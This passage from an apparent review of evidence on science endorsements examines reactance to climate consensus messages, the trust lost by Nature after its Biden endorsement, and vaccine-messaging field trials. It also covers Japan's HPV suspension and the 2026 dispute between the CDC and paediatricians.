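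Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, tested whether unreliable measurement could explain apparent backfire. In two experiments, with 388 and 532 Americans, they asked people to rate their belief in 21 false claims, corrected the claims for about half of the participants, and asked everyone to rate them again three weeks later. No claim backfired more among people who saw corrections than among those who did not. The less reliable the question, the more often belief in the claim rose (the correlations were −0.61 and −0.73). Backfire did not depend on how important people thought a claim was or how strongly they had believed it, although the standard explanation of political backfire predicts that both should matter. The participants were mostly young, and the researchers did not seek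 out committed conspiracy theorists, so the result may not hold for the most hostile audiences.

### Messages that annoy people and still persuade

Researchers have tested consensus messages for reactance more than any other form of endorsement. Ma, Dixon and Hmielowski (2019) reported that reading about the climate consensus produced reactance among people who question climate change, especially Republicans. Van der Linden and colleagues tried to replicate this in a large national sample and concluded that the messages do not cause reactance (*Exposure to Scientific Consensus Does Not Cause Psychological Reactance*, 2019), though conservatives thought them more manipulative than liberals did. Chinn and Hart then used both teams' procedures to compare them (*Climate Change Consensus Messages Cause Reactance*, 2023). They found that the messages did cause reactance, particularly among Republicans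 and people who do not believe that humans are changing the climate, and warned that the messages might backfire with those audiences.

None of these studies settled whether the annoyed readers ended up less supportive than they would have been with no message. Ma and colleagues found that reactance reduced support for climate policy, but that was only part of the message's effect. If the message also raised support by teaching people something, its total effect could still be positive.

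Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, estimated the total by pooling 20 American experiments with 19,200 participants. Consensus messages had a small positive effect on climate attitudes, including belief, perceived risk and support for policy (*g* = 0.09). By political group, the results were:

| Group | Effect (*g*) | 95% interval |
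|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 0.11 | 0.06 to 0.16 |
| Moderates | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Conservatives | 0.06 | −0.003 to 0.13 |

The difference between liberals and conservatives was not significant, although 20 experiments are too few to rule out a modest one. Other kinds of climate message did about equally well with both groups (0.08). In a new study of conservatives, plausible results range from −0.06 to 0.19, so an occasional small reversal would not be surprising. Trust in the experts may also matter less than expected, since the message in the 27-country test was no more effective among people who trusted climate scientists more.

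A message can provoke reactance in some readers and persuade others. Suppose it lowers support by 0.2 standard deviations among the fifth of conservatives it annoys and raises support by 0.125 among the rest. Average support among conservatives then rises by 0.06, the same result as if every conservative's support had risen by that amount. A message can also annoy and persuade the same reader, who may resent a slogan about 97% of scientists but still remember the number.

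An ordinary experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities, because nobody can observe how the same person would have answered without the message. In principle, mixed reactions make answers vary more in the group that read the message, but in this example the variation would grow by less than 1%, and researchers would need more than 100,000 people in each group to detect it reliably. It is more practical to recruit many committed sceptics and measure both their support and their irritation.

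### Damage to the endorser

Reactance concerns how a message affects people's views of its subject, but an endorsement can also change what they think of the speaker. The best evidence on this is an experiment on *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden, reported in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*. Floyd Zhang of Stanford University randomly assigned 4,260 Americans to read either a summary of the endorsement or a notice about the journal's new visual design. The experiment ran in July and August 2021, when the Delta variant of Covid-19 was spreading.

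Among Trump supporters, news that *Nature* had endorsed Biden lowered confidence that the journal is well informed by 0.85 standard deviations and confidence that it is unbiased by 0.63. Among Biden supporters, these measures rose by 0.11 and 0.05, and only the first gain was statistically significant. In a population split evenly between the two groups, average confidence that the journal is well informed would fall by about 0.37 standard deviations, three times the pooled effect of a consensus message on personal belief. The endorsement had no detectable effect on participants' opinions of how well either candidate had handled the pandemic or would use science.

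The damage also extended beyond the journal's reputation. Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants, from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic (a large American medical centre) or news websites. In the control group, 37% of Trump supporters asked for *Nature*'s articles. The share was 14 percentage points lower among those who had read about the endorsement. They could still choose the Mayo Clinic, so this does not prove that they went without the information. Reading about the endorsement also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations.

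Before participants saw the message, Zhang asked them how likely they thought it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. Among Trump supporters, trust fell two to three times as far in those who had thought an endorsement not at all likely as in those who were certain of it. This pattern suggests that they had learned something about the journal and revised their opinion of it, as Bayes' rule would predict. If the message had merely put them in a bad mood, the drop would not have depended on what they had expected.

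The experiment measured the effect of hearing about such an endorsement, but many people never hear about it. Zhang did not question participants again later, so the loss of trust may have faded. Endorsing a candidate is also an extreme case. Kotcher and colleagues found in 2017 that scientists who advocated particular climate policies lost little or no credibility. A medical association that recommends a vaccine is more like those scientists than like *Nature*, unless the audience associates the vaccine with one political party.

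### Harm to what lacks an endorsement

When people expect an endorsement, they can learn from its absence. Suppose again that a listener starts out 40% sure that a technology is safe, and that the selective board labels only the products it approves, so refused and unassessed products look the same. If the board assesses a tenth of all products, a missing label lowers the listener's belief only slightly, to 38%. The belief falls to 29% if the board assesses half of all products, and to 4.5% if it assesses all of them.

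The listener is reasoning correctly but still loses confidence in some safe products. When the board assesses half the market, confidence in the product of a small company that cannot afford an assessment falls by 11 points, although the product has not changed. The calculation assumes that the board picks products at random. If companies choose whether to apply, and those with unsafe products tend not to, a missing label is even stronger evidence that a product is unsafe. Experimenters have reported lower trust in AI systems that lack a label.

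### How common each kind appears to be

Reversal is rare. Wood and Porter found none among 52 issues. If the true rate on such issues were above about 6%, the chance of finding none would have been less than 5%. Their issues came from American politics, so this limit may not hold elsewhere. The most likely exceptions are messages that report less agreement than the audience expected. The experiment on extraterrestrial life used such a message, and people there were probably responding sensibly to a weak endorsement.

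Hardening among a minority is plausible but hard to measure. Endorsements do annoy some audiences, but the evidence that this annoyance leaves them more opposed comes mainly from subgroup results like the one in the MMR experiment. That result is too strong to dismiss as chance, but the most similar one, from the flu experiment, did not replicate. Damage to the endorser is probably common when a scientific body takes a side in an election and much less common when it speaks within its expertise, but most endorsement experiments don't measure what people think of the endorser afterwards. Harm to the unendorsed should be the most widespread of the four effects, since it requires only that people know about the endorsement, but researchers have measured it least.

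## Field trials that measured what people did

Most of the experiments described so far ended with a questionnaire, where it is easy to tick "likely to get it". To get a vaccine, a person has to book an appointment, turn up, and accept a sore arm and whatever risk still worries them. Some people who say yes never get round to it. *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, which measured only intentions, therefore recommends that future studies look at uptake.

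Nearly all the trials that measured behaviour concern vaccines, because vaccination is a single act on a known date, governments record it, and people decide for themselves or their children. Covid-19 also meant that most adults in many countries faced the same decision within about a year. By contrast, people buy GM food in many small purchases, often without knowing what it contains, and governments or towns decide on nuclear power and fluoridated water for them. Even during the pandemic, few researchers measured behaviour. *The Evaluation of a Social Media Campaign to Increase COVID-19 Testing*, which reports a trial among migrant groups, cites only one earlier social media trial that measured what people did to avoid infection.

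### The Czech trial

The best evidence that an endorsement can change behaviour comes from the Czech Republic. For *Communicating doctors’ consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (2022), Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues first surveyed doctors in February 2021. They worked with the Czech Medical Chamber, which every doctor in the country must join, to contact the 70% of members who deal with it electronically, and 9,650 (24%) replied. Of these, 89% trusted the approved Covid-19 vaccines, 2% did not, and 9% didn't know. Some 90% had already had the vaccine or wanted it, and 95% would recommend it to healthy patients.

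The survey was probably about right, because 88% of Czech doctors later had the vaccine even though no profession was required to. Without that evidence, the 24% response rate would be a reason for doubt, since enthusiasts may be more likely to reply.

The public thought that doctors were divided. In a broadly representative sample of 2,101 adults, people guessed on average that 61% of doctors trusted the vaccines, and the most common guess was 50%. Nearly nine in ten guessed too low. Most guesses (76%) fell between 20% and 80%, so the public was not split between people who thought doctors were in favour and people who thought they were against. The researchers suspect that journalists caused much of the error by giving equal time to each side, but they did not test this.

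On 15 March 2021 the researchers randomly chose 1,050 of these people and showed them three charts of the doctors' answers, each with a short written summary. The other 1,051 saw nothing about doctors. Only 9% of the sample had been vaccinated by then, and most people would not be eligible for many weeks. The researchers returned 11 times before the end of November to ask everyone whether they had had the vaccine, and between 76% and 92% replied each time. The differences between the two groups were:

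| Outcome | Gain among people who saw the charts |
|---|---|
| Estimated share of doctors who trust the vaccines, two weeks later | +5 points |
| Estimated share of doctors who want the vaccine, two weeks later | +6 points |
| Intends to get vaccinated, two weeks later | +3 points |
| Has had at least one dose, July to November | +3.5 to +4.4 points |
| Intends to get a booster, September and November | about +4 points |

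The two figures for vaccination come from different statistical methods. By chance, the people who saw the charts were slightly less likely to have been vaccinated at the start and had slightly lower estimates of doctors' support. The researchers' preplanned analysis does not adjust for these differences and gives 3.5 points, while an analysis that does gives 4.4. Both have a margin of error of about 3 points. Between 70% and 75% of the group that saw no charts had been vaccinated by then, so the charts cut the unvaccinated share by 13% to 16%. CERGE-EI's *Correcting public misperceptions about medical doctors' opinions persistently increases Covid-19 vaccinations* (2022), a press release from an economics institute in Prague where one of the researchers works, gives a cut of up to 20%, which is somewhat high.

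People reported their own vaccinations, so those who had seen the charts might have felt more pressure to say yes. To check this, a different polling company asked the same people about vaccination two weeks after the last round, in a survey that looked unrelated. Of the 1,672 who answered, only two denied a vaccination they had reported earlier, one from each group. The researchers also asked the 1,414 people who reported a vaccination to copy details from their official EU certificate, such as the technical description of the vaccine, which few people would know by heart. Of these, 96% said they had the certificate with them, and independent raters judged that more than 94% of those had really looked at it. These rates were very similar in the two groups. False reports should also have produced a gap between the groups at once, but the gap opened gradually as vaccines became available.

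The gap then stayed at about 4 points from July to November, even though anyone could get vaccinated and a severe wave of Covid-19 hit the country in the autumn. The charts therefore did more than speed up vaccinations that would have happened anyway. The gain came mainly from people who had underestimated doctors' trust in the vaccines and people who had not intended to get vaccinated. This pattern is expected if the information caused the change, but only about one person in eight had not underestimated doctors' trust, and the researchers call these comparisons tentative.

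### How a small change of mind adds four points

The four-point rise in vaccination is about the same size, in standard deviations, as the small effects of consensus messages on belief. On the bell-curve assumption, an effect as large as the pooled effect on belief would raise vaccination from 72% to about 76%. Unusually, the effect did not shrink between belief and behaviour. In the 27-country climate experiment, by contrast, support for public action hardly changed.

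One reason may be that the Czech public underestimated doctors' trust in the vaccines by 28 points on average, while participants in the climate experiment underestimated the consensus by only 12. Another may be that people already ask doctors for advice on this kind of decision. Czechs' trust in doctors is close to the median of 29 countries, so the result doesn't seem to depend on unusually high trust. The charts also showed that doctors wanted the vaccine for themselves, which may be harder to dismiss than an opinion.

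Timing probably mattered at least as much. In March 2021 nearly every Czech adult would have to decide within a few months whether to get vaccinated, and many had not made up their minds. The Polish consensus message raised perceived consensus at least as much as the Czech charts did, but it came after most people had decided, and it changed neither attitudes nor intentions. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* also reports that a version of the message designed to provoke less reactance worked no better. The Polish researchers did not record vaccinations, and nobody seems to have repeated the Czech trial in another country with vaccination as the outcome.

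Timing may also explain why the effect lasted. If beliefs about doctors faded as fast as perceived consensus did in the American climate research, the Czech difference of 5 points at the end of March would have shrunk to about 0.2 points by July. The charts probably led some people to decide in favour of the vaccine, or at least to stop ruling it out, while the figure was fresh in their minds. People can keep to a decision after forgetting the reason for it, and a vaccination cannot be reversed.

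The true gain may still be smaller than 4 points. In a trial of this size, only an estimate of about 3 points or more is statistically significant, and estimates that reach that threshold tend to be too high.

### Doctors on video

The Czech participants had agreed to answer surveys and most probably paid attention to the charts, whereas a health campaign has to reach people who are busy with something else. *Digital Public Health Interventions at Scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2022) evaluated about $40 million of social media advertisements by 174 public health organisations, aimed at raising Covid-19 vaccination in the first year of the rollout.

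Doctors have influenced behaviour in this way at least once. In late 2020, American doctors and nurses recorded 20-second videos on their phones asking people to stay at home for Thanksgiving and Christmas. Breza, Stanford and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel*, showed the videos as Facebook advertisements in randomly chosen postal areas across 820 counties. The advertisements reached 12 million people before Thanksgiving and 23 million before Christmas. The campaign covered three quarters of the areas in some counties and a quarter in the others. Phone location data from Facebook users showed that people in the counties with more coverage travelled about 1 percentage point less in the three days before each holiday, but were no more likely to stay at home on the day itself.

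In the two weeks starting five days after each holiday, Covid-19 infections were 3.5% lower in areas that received the campaign than in comparison areas (interval 0.7% to 6.2%). Infection rates in the two groups had been similar beforehand, which makes a chance difference less likely. But the fall is large for such a small change in travel, so the true effect may be nearer the bottom of the interval.

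The researchers also worried that the campaign would backfire, so after some hostile, political comments at Thanksgiving, they dropped 60 rural counties with strong support for Donald Trump from the Christmas campaign. They later found that the campaign's effect on infections after Thanksgiving did not differ significantly between those counties and the others.

A year later, many of the same researchers tried the same method with vaccines. *The impact of large-scale social media advertising campaigns on COVID-19 vaccination*, by Ho, Breza and colleagues, reports two trials in the winter of 2021–22, one in 1,397 American counties and one in France. Doctors and nurses, usually in uniform, spent about 30 seconds answering a common question, such as whether the vaccine changes a person's DNA. Some viewers instead saw a version that encouraged them to share vaccine information with friends, and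 some Americans saw a third that suggested asking their most influential friends to spread the word. The campaigns reached 29 million people, but none had a detectable effect on vaccination.

The trials were large enough to rule out all but very small effects. During the American campaign, the share of people with a first dose rose by 2.34 percentage points in counties without advertisements. The videos could have increased new vaccinations by at most about 5.5%, or 0.13 points. In France, the upper limit on the effect was 0.02 points.

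People may have paid too little attention. About half of the American viewers watched for three seconds, but only 3% to 5% watched half of a video. Suppose the videos raised vaccination by 4 points among those who watched half, as the charts did in the Czech trial, and had no effect on anyone else. The average gain among everyone reached would then have been 0.12 to 0.2 points, about the smallest effect the American trial could detect. Inattention can't easily explain the French result, though. In France, 9% to 10% watched half of a video, so the same calculation gives nearly 0.4 points, about 20 times the French limit. People also watched these videos for longer than the holiday videos, which had worked.

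Ho and colleagues think that opinions had hardened by then. In the summer of 2021 the French government had introduced strong incentives to get vaccinated, and those who still refused were determined. The Omicron variant also weakened the case for vaccination, because it seemed milder and could more easily infect vaccinated people. Many viewers of the holiday videos, by contrast, were still deciding whether to follow the advice.

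In the most recent of these trials, from 2025, patients heard from their own doctors. According to CIDRAP's *Doctor video, infographic urging flu vaccination works to increase uptake in kids*, the trial covered 22,233 patients of the University of California, Los Angeles and 21 primary care physicians. Some patients received a video from their doctor about the flu vaccine, some received an infographic with the doctor's photograph, and the rest received usual care. By the end of the 2023–24 season, 48.0% of the video group, 47.5% of the infographic group and 46.9% of the usual-care group had been vaccinated, and the differences were not significant. The video group did get vaccinated earlier. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports that 45.3% of them had been vaccinated by 31 December, and its figures imply about 43.3% for usual care. The video seems to have mainly brought vaccinations forward,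 which the Czech charts did not.

Among children, vaccination was higher with the video (58.4%) than with usual care (54.5%), according to Epocrates, a reference service for doctors. That gain of about 4 points matches the Czech trial's, but it comes from a subgroup. If it is real, parents may have less fixed views about a child's flu vaccine than adults have about their own. Most adults have had years to form a habit of getting or skipping the flu vaccine, and probably already know what their doctor thinks of it.

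### Celebrities, laypeople and Donald Trump

Celebrities have far more followers than doctors. Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (*Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?*, 2023) recruited 46 Indonesian celebrities and organisations in 2015 and 2016, who together had 11 million followers on Twitter (now X). Each let the researchers post up to 33 messages about immunisation from their account. The researchers drew the messages at random from a bank approved by the Ministry of Health.

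At the time, Twitter showed readers only who had written a message and who had passed it on to them. If a celebrity shared an ordinary user's message and a follower shared it again, that follower's own followers could not see that a celebrity was involved. Readers liked or shared messages 72% more often when they could see that a celebrity had written them. Adding a medical source, such as the ministry's account, reduced sharing by 27%. Perhaps people share information partly to show that they can spot what is worth knowing, and get less credit for it when the source is official. The drop in sharing doesn't show that medical sources are less persuasive, because people can believe a message without sharing it.

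To look for effects on vaccination, the researchers telephoned 2,441 Twitter users after about half of the celebrities had posted. For every 15 extra campaign messages in their feeds, people were about 13% more likely to report a recent immunisation among their neighbours' children (from a base of 36%) and about 16% more likely to report one among friends' children (from 35%). The researchers call this evidence suggestive. People who saw the campaign may have talked about immunisation more, and so heard about more cases. The researchers detected no effect on the immunisation of users' own children, though the trial could have missed a substantial one.

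In *Experimental Evidence on the Effectiveness of Nonexperts for Improving Vaccine Demand*, Alsan and Eichmeyer (2024) tested whether a medical expert is the right messenger. They recruited 2,893 Black and White American men without a college education who had not had that season's flu vaccine, and each watched an actor recommend it. For 845 of the Black participants, the actor was also Black and wore either a white coat and stethoscope or a plain short-sleeved shirt while reading a nearly identical script.

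Participants rated the man in the shirt 0.54 standard deviations less qualified and trustworthy to give medical advice, but they remembered more of what he said. They were also 9 points more willing to get a Covid-19 vaccine. Several weeks later, they were 15 points more likely to report that they or someone in their household had gotten the flu vaccine.

That is nearly four times the Czech gain, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Many participants dropped out before the follow-up, and pharmacies recorded fewer than 1% of the trial's free-vaccine coupons as used, although 15.5% of follow-up participants said they had used theirs. The researchers think pharmacists mostly billed insurers instead. Every participant watched a video, so we can't tell whether the man in the white coat was better or worse than no messenger. The lay messenger had his strongest effect on intentions among men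 who had never had a flu vaccine. Among men vaccinated in the past two years, intentions rose more when the doctor was of their own race, or when a White doctor acknowledged that the medical community may have broken their trust in the past. Neither approach significantly increased reported vaccination.

In survey experiments, endorsements from Republican leaders raised unvaccinated Republicans' intentions to get vaccinated. Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, tested whether Trump's support could increase actual vaccination. In a national survey in late summer, 40% of unvaccinated Republicans had a great deal of confidence in his advice on the vaccine, compared with 23% for their own doctor's advice and 11% for the scientific community's.

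In October 2021, researchers spent nearly $100,000 on YouTube to show a 27-second compilation of news clips about Trump's support for the COVID-19 vaccine. They chose counties where fewer than half of residents were vaccinated and randomly assigned 1,014 of them to receive the video. The average treated county recorded 103 more first doses than expected, or about 104,000 across all treated counties, at roughly one dollar per additional vaccination.

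That estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval running from about 50 fewer vaccinations per county to about 260 more. The researchers used a one-tailed test, which counts only increases as evidence, and found a 9.7% probability that chance alone would produce a gain this large. The usual two-tailed test would give about 19%. The advertisement ran 11.6 million times, and about 12% of viewers watched it to the end, so the estimate implies roughly one vaccination for every 13 complete viewings. That is hard to believe of a 27-second advertisement, and the true effect is probably much smaller.

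The effect was also larger in counties where support for Trump was below the sample median of 69%, though it might have been smaller there if people follow their party's leader. Larsen and colleagues suggest that social pressure against the vaccine was stronger in the most conservative places, where crowds booed Trump that autumn for recommending it. They didn't test an advertisement without Trump, so they can't say whether his name made the difference.

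### Endorsement compared with other nudges

Health agencies could spend the same money on reminders, cash or prizes. Bartoš and colleagues and Larsen and colleagues set their own results beside studies of other ways to raise Covid-19 vaccination:

| Approach | Result |
|---|---|
| Telling Czechs what doctors think | 3.5 to 4.4 points more vaccinated |
| The most successful low-cost nudges, such as text-message reminders | Up to 5 points more vaccinated |
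| Telling health workers about vaccinated colleagues | About 3 points more registered for vaccination |
| Telling people how many others intend to get vaccinated | 1.9 points more intended to |
| Cash payments in Sweden | More vaccinated, at $24 per vaccination |
| $50 for American patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes | No increase |
| State lotteries in the US | No gain in two studies, and gains in some states in two others, at $68 and $82 per vaccination |

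These figures come from different countries and stages of the pandemic, so small differences between rows mean little. The Czech charts did about as well as the best cheap nudges, but they seem to have influenced different people. Alsan and Eichmeyer write that reminders and easier access work particularly well on people who already plan to get vaccinated, whereas the Czech gain came mainly from people who had not planned to. Using both might therefore raise vaccination more than either alone, but none of these trials combined them.

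## What happened when official recommendations changed

When a government changes its advice, the whole country may hear of it at once. Researchers can't choose who hears the endorsement, as they do in a field trial, so they have to estimate afterwards what would have happened without the change.

### Estimating an effect without random assignment

In an interrupted time series, researchers extend the trend from before the change and treat the gap between that projection and the actual figures as the effect. Suppose vaccine uptake was rising by one percentage point a month and stood at 60% when the government withdrew its recommendation. The projection for six months later is 66%. If actual uptake is then 50%, the estimated effect is a loss of 16 points, although uptake fell by only 10.

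In a difference-in-differences analysis, researchers compare people affected by the change with people who were not:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{affected}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{unaffected}}$$

In the poll by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, trust in the CDC's recommendations fell by 27 points in the year to spring 2026, while trust in state health departments' recommendations fell by 14, from 80% to 66%. About 13 points of the CDC's loss therefore seem specific to it, assuming that trust in the two would otherwise have moved in parallel. This estimate is too low if anger at the CDC also reduced trust in the state departments.

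Both methods also include the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. A government that stops recommending a vaccine usually stops sending reminders too. Clinics may order fewer doses, insurers may stop paying, and newspapers will report the story. Any of these can reduce uptake even if nobody's opinion of the vaccine has changed. Governments also tend to withdraw advice in response to alarming news, which would have put some people off the vaccine anyway.

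### Japan's HPV vaccine

The human papillomavirus (HPV) causes most cervical cancer. Japan began funding a vaccine against it in 2010, and coverage among girls aged 12 to 16 reached 70–80%, according to *Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries*. In 2013 the government added the vaccine to the national programme, then suspended its "proactive" recommendation a few months later, after reports of girls with severe pain and other symptoms. Investigators later found no causal link between the vaccine and these symptoms. Girls could still get the vaccine free if their families asked for it, but coverage fell below 1% within a year.

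The fall in HPV vaccination coverage in Japan varied by birth year. Yagi, Ueda and colleagues (2024), in *Human Papillomavirus Vaccination by Birth Fiscal Year in Japan*, reanalyzed published data on 9.4 million women and girls. Coverage was between 53% and 79% among those born in fiscal years 1994 to 1999, and between 0.8% and 25% among those born in fiscal years 2000 to 2010. The commonly cited fall from about 70% to under 1% is therefore accurate only for the worst-affected girls.

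The price did not change, so it can't explain the fall, but news coverage could explain some of it. In March 2013 the *Asahi Shimbun*, a leading newspaper, published a story about a teenager who had trouble walking and doing maths after her vaccination, and other newspapers' coverage then became markedly negative. The suspension followed within about three months, too soon for a time series to separate its effect from that of the coverage.

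Ireland is a rough comparison. A similar scare there cut uptake from about 87% to about 51% in two years, even though the health service kept recommending the vaccine. If Japanese parents would have reacted to the news as Irish parents did, the news accounts for about half of Japan's fall, and the suspension and missing reminders account for the rest. But Irish girls are vaccinated at school and Japanese girls at clinics, so a Japanese family has to do more when no letter arrives. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of lost confidence from the effect of missing letters in the remaining half.

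The government announced in November 2021 that it would recommend the vaccine again, and did so from April 2022. At the same time, local authorities reissued vaccination coupons and reminders, and women born between 1997 and 2005 got three years of free catch-up doses, according to the review *Overcoming HPV Vaccine Hesitancy in Japan*. Even so, only about 39% of eligible women and girls had received a dose by 2024. Yagi and colleagues calculated that if girls continued to get vaccinated at the 2022 rate, coverage would level off at 43%, less than half the World Health Organization's 90% target.

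The pace of HPV vaccination in Osaka changed sharply. *Area Socioeconomic Status, Vaccination Access, and Female Human Papillomavirus Vaccination* gives the city's cumulative uptake as 69.5% in fiscal year 2011, 17.4% in 2020 and 21.6% in 2022. These percentages understate the recovery, because each new year group of mostly unvaccinated girls enlarges the population. About 21,400 of the girls had a first dose before the suspension. By subtraction, about 3,800 more had one by the end of fiscal 2020, and nearly 15,000 did in the next two years. The yearly number rose about fifteenfold, although part of that rise came from women catching up on missed doses.

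### The pauses and approvals of 2021

In March 2021 Denmark, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and other European countries stopped using AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine after reports of rare blood clots. The European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, concluded on 18 March that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks. Most of these countries resumed using it within days, often only for older people, but Denmark never did.

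YouGov polled Europeans before and during the pause in AstraZeneca vaccinations. The share who thought the vaccine safe fell from 54% to 36% in Italy and from 59% to 38% in Spain. In France 61% now thought it unsafe, as did 55% in Germany. In Britain, which did not pause, 77% still thought it safe, though national pride in a vaccine developed at Oxford may explain part of the difference. Opinion of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines held up, so people seem to have taken the pause as news about the AstraZeneca vaccine only.

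The United States paused use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine on 13 April 2021, after six women among nearly seven million recipients developed a rare and severe type of blood clot, and lifted the pause ten days later. In a *Washington Post*–ABC News poll during the pause, fewer than half of adults considered this vaccine safe, compared with more than seven in ten for Pfizer's and Moderna's.

It is much less clear whether the pause reduced vaccination overall. The national pace fell from a peak of about 3.4 million doses a day in mid-April to about 2 million by mid-May, a decline that began around the time of the pause. But the Johnson & Johnson vaccine made up only a small part of the supply, and a fall was due at about that time anyway, because every state had opened vaccination to all adults by 19 April and many of the keenest people had already been vaccinated.

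The effect of full approval is hard to isolate because other events also pushed vaccination up. Before the US Food and Drug Administration fully approved Pfizer's vaccine on 23 August 2021, about three in ten unvaccinated adults had told KFF's pollsters that full approval would make them more likely to get vaccinated. First doses had been rising since July, as the Delta variant spread, and were falling again by mid-September. Approval also cleared the way for mandates, and the Defense Department announced one for the armed forces the next day. When KFF asked newly vaccinated people for their major reasons, about 15% named full approval and nearly 40% named the Delta surge. In the 2020 conjoint experiment, full approval made people only 3 points more likely to choose a vaccine than emergency authorisation did, which also suggests a small effect.

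### The split between the CDC and the paediatricians

For decades, the CDC and the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) gave American parents nearly the same vaccine advice. The CDC based its advice on recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts. In 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members and appointed others.

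In December 2025 the CDC stopped recommending hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn. The next month the AAP advised giving it to all infants within 24 hours of birth, as the CDC previously had, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Stark Divide*. On 5 January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children from 17 to 11. Mosbergen (2026), in *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines*, lists the six it dropped: Covid-19, flu, hepatitis A, hepatitis B, rotavirus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of serious lung infections in babies. The CDC still recommended them for children at high risk, and other parents could choose them after talking to a doctor.

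Pharmaceutical Executive's *Pediatricians Mostly Side With AAP Over CDC in Vaccine Guidance Debate* (2026) reports that the AAP published its own vaccine schedule, covering 18 diseases, and that many paediatricians preferred it to the CDC's. The AMA and a dozen other professional bodies endorsed the AAP schedule.

The AAP and other medical groups also sued. On 16 March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, blocked the January cuts, set aside the votes Kennedy's panel had taken, and barred 13 of its members from serving. He found that Kennedy had broken a law requiring balanced advisory panels and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The administration appealed only the order barring the 13 members. At the hearing on 6 October, some of the appeal judges questioned Murphy's justification for that order.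 The panel had not met since his ruling.

In August President Trump signed an executive order calling for cuts similar to the CDC's. Legal scholars told Mosbergen that the order could not change the schedule by itself, because federal law requires a separate process. The July 2025 schedule was then in effect, with routine vaccines for 16 diseases. It left Covid-19 vaccination for healthy children to parents and doctors, a policy the AAP disagrees with for children under two. In California, a coalition of states is pursuing a separate challenge to the cuts.

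The CDC's reduced schedule was in force for just ten weeks, and only about half of the 1,426 adults in KFF's mid-January poll had heard anything about the changes. Confusion about official advice persisted into the autumn, when about one in three Americans said RFK Jr. recommends the measles vaccine and an equal share said he does not (Rozansky, 2026, *About 1 in 3 Americans Say RFK Jr. Recommends Measles Vaccine*).

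#### Trust in the CDC

Kennedy predicted that the January cuts would "rebuild trust in public health". Among people who had heard of them, 53% told KFF that the changes made them trust federal health agencies less, 14% said more, and 33% said it made no difference. Supporters of Kennedy's Make America Healthy Again movement were evenly divided (28% more, 27% less). The Harvard poll shows where the CDC lost trust:

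| Trust the CDC's health recommendations | Spring 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 92% | 34% | −58 |
| Independents | 77% | 47% | −30 |
| Republicans | 63% | 67% | +4 |
| All adults | 77% | 50% | −27 |

Before that, overall trust had stayed near 75% since 2022, so no existing trend explains the fall. But its size and pattern differ between polls. In an Axios/Ipsos poll, trust in the federal government's childhood vaccine recommendations fell by only 11 points, from 71% in June 2025 to 60%, and Republicans lost some trust too. In KFF's poll, which asked about reliable vaccine information, 55% of Democrats still trusted the CDC, down from 88% in September 2023. The KFF and Harvard results may differ because Democrats separate the agency's vaccine information from its general advice, or because the polls were taken two months apart.

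#### Which advice people follow

The Annenberg surveys in which Americans preferred professional bodies' advice to the CDC's also show whether the cuts strengthened that preference. The pollsters asked about the AMA and the CDC both before the cuts and after them:

| If the AMA and the CDC disagreed on a vaccine's safety | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would accept the AMA's advice | 35% | 34% |
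| Would accept the CDC's advice | 16% | 15% |
| Neither | 21% | 17% |
| Not sure | 27% | 34% |

Preference for the doctors' association did not grow, even though the CDC changed its advice on newborns and cut the schedule between the polls. The main shift was towards "not sure". Parents who can't decide between the two bodies may simply ask their own paediatrician, who probably follows the AAP. If so, the polls overstate how many families lack advice.

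#### Confidence in vaccines and uptake

Confidence in the vaccines themselves has fallen much less than trust in the CDC. The share of adults who call childhood vaccines "very safe" was 70% in 2022, 63% in 2025 and 57% in 2026. If the share had kept falling at its 2022 to 2025 rate of about 2.3 points a year, it would have been about 61% in 2026, some 4 points above the actual figure. This crude interrupted time series has only two data points before the change, and the gap is not much larger than the polls' margin of error. The 2026 figure is still above the 54% recorded in 2019, so some of the decline may be a return to normal after the pandemic.

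In KFF's January poll, 81% were confident that the MMR vaccine is safe for children and 82% that the polio vaccine is. Both had stayed on the childhood schedule. Confidence was lower in vaccines the government had stopped recommending for all children: 70% for hepatitis B, 65% for flu and 48% for Covid-19. The change in advice can't be credited with the whole difference, because the Covid-19 vaccine has divided Republicans and Democrats since 2021, and officials may have chosen to drop the vaccines that already had the least support.

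Vaccination rates take longer to respond. In the 2024–25 school year, 92.5% of kindergartners had received the MMR vaccine, according to CIDRAP's *New US poll identifies large ‘malleable middle’ on vaccine misinformation* (2026). That was already down from the year before and below the 95% target, and the school year was nearly over when Kennedy replaced the advisers. Children usually have their first MMR dose soon after their first birthday, so a parent deterred in 2026 will not affect kindergarten figures until about 2030. The hepatitis B dose given at birth should show an effect much sooner, because parents decide within a day of the birth.

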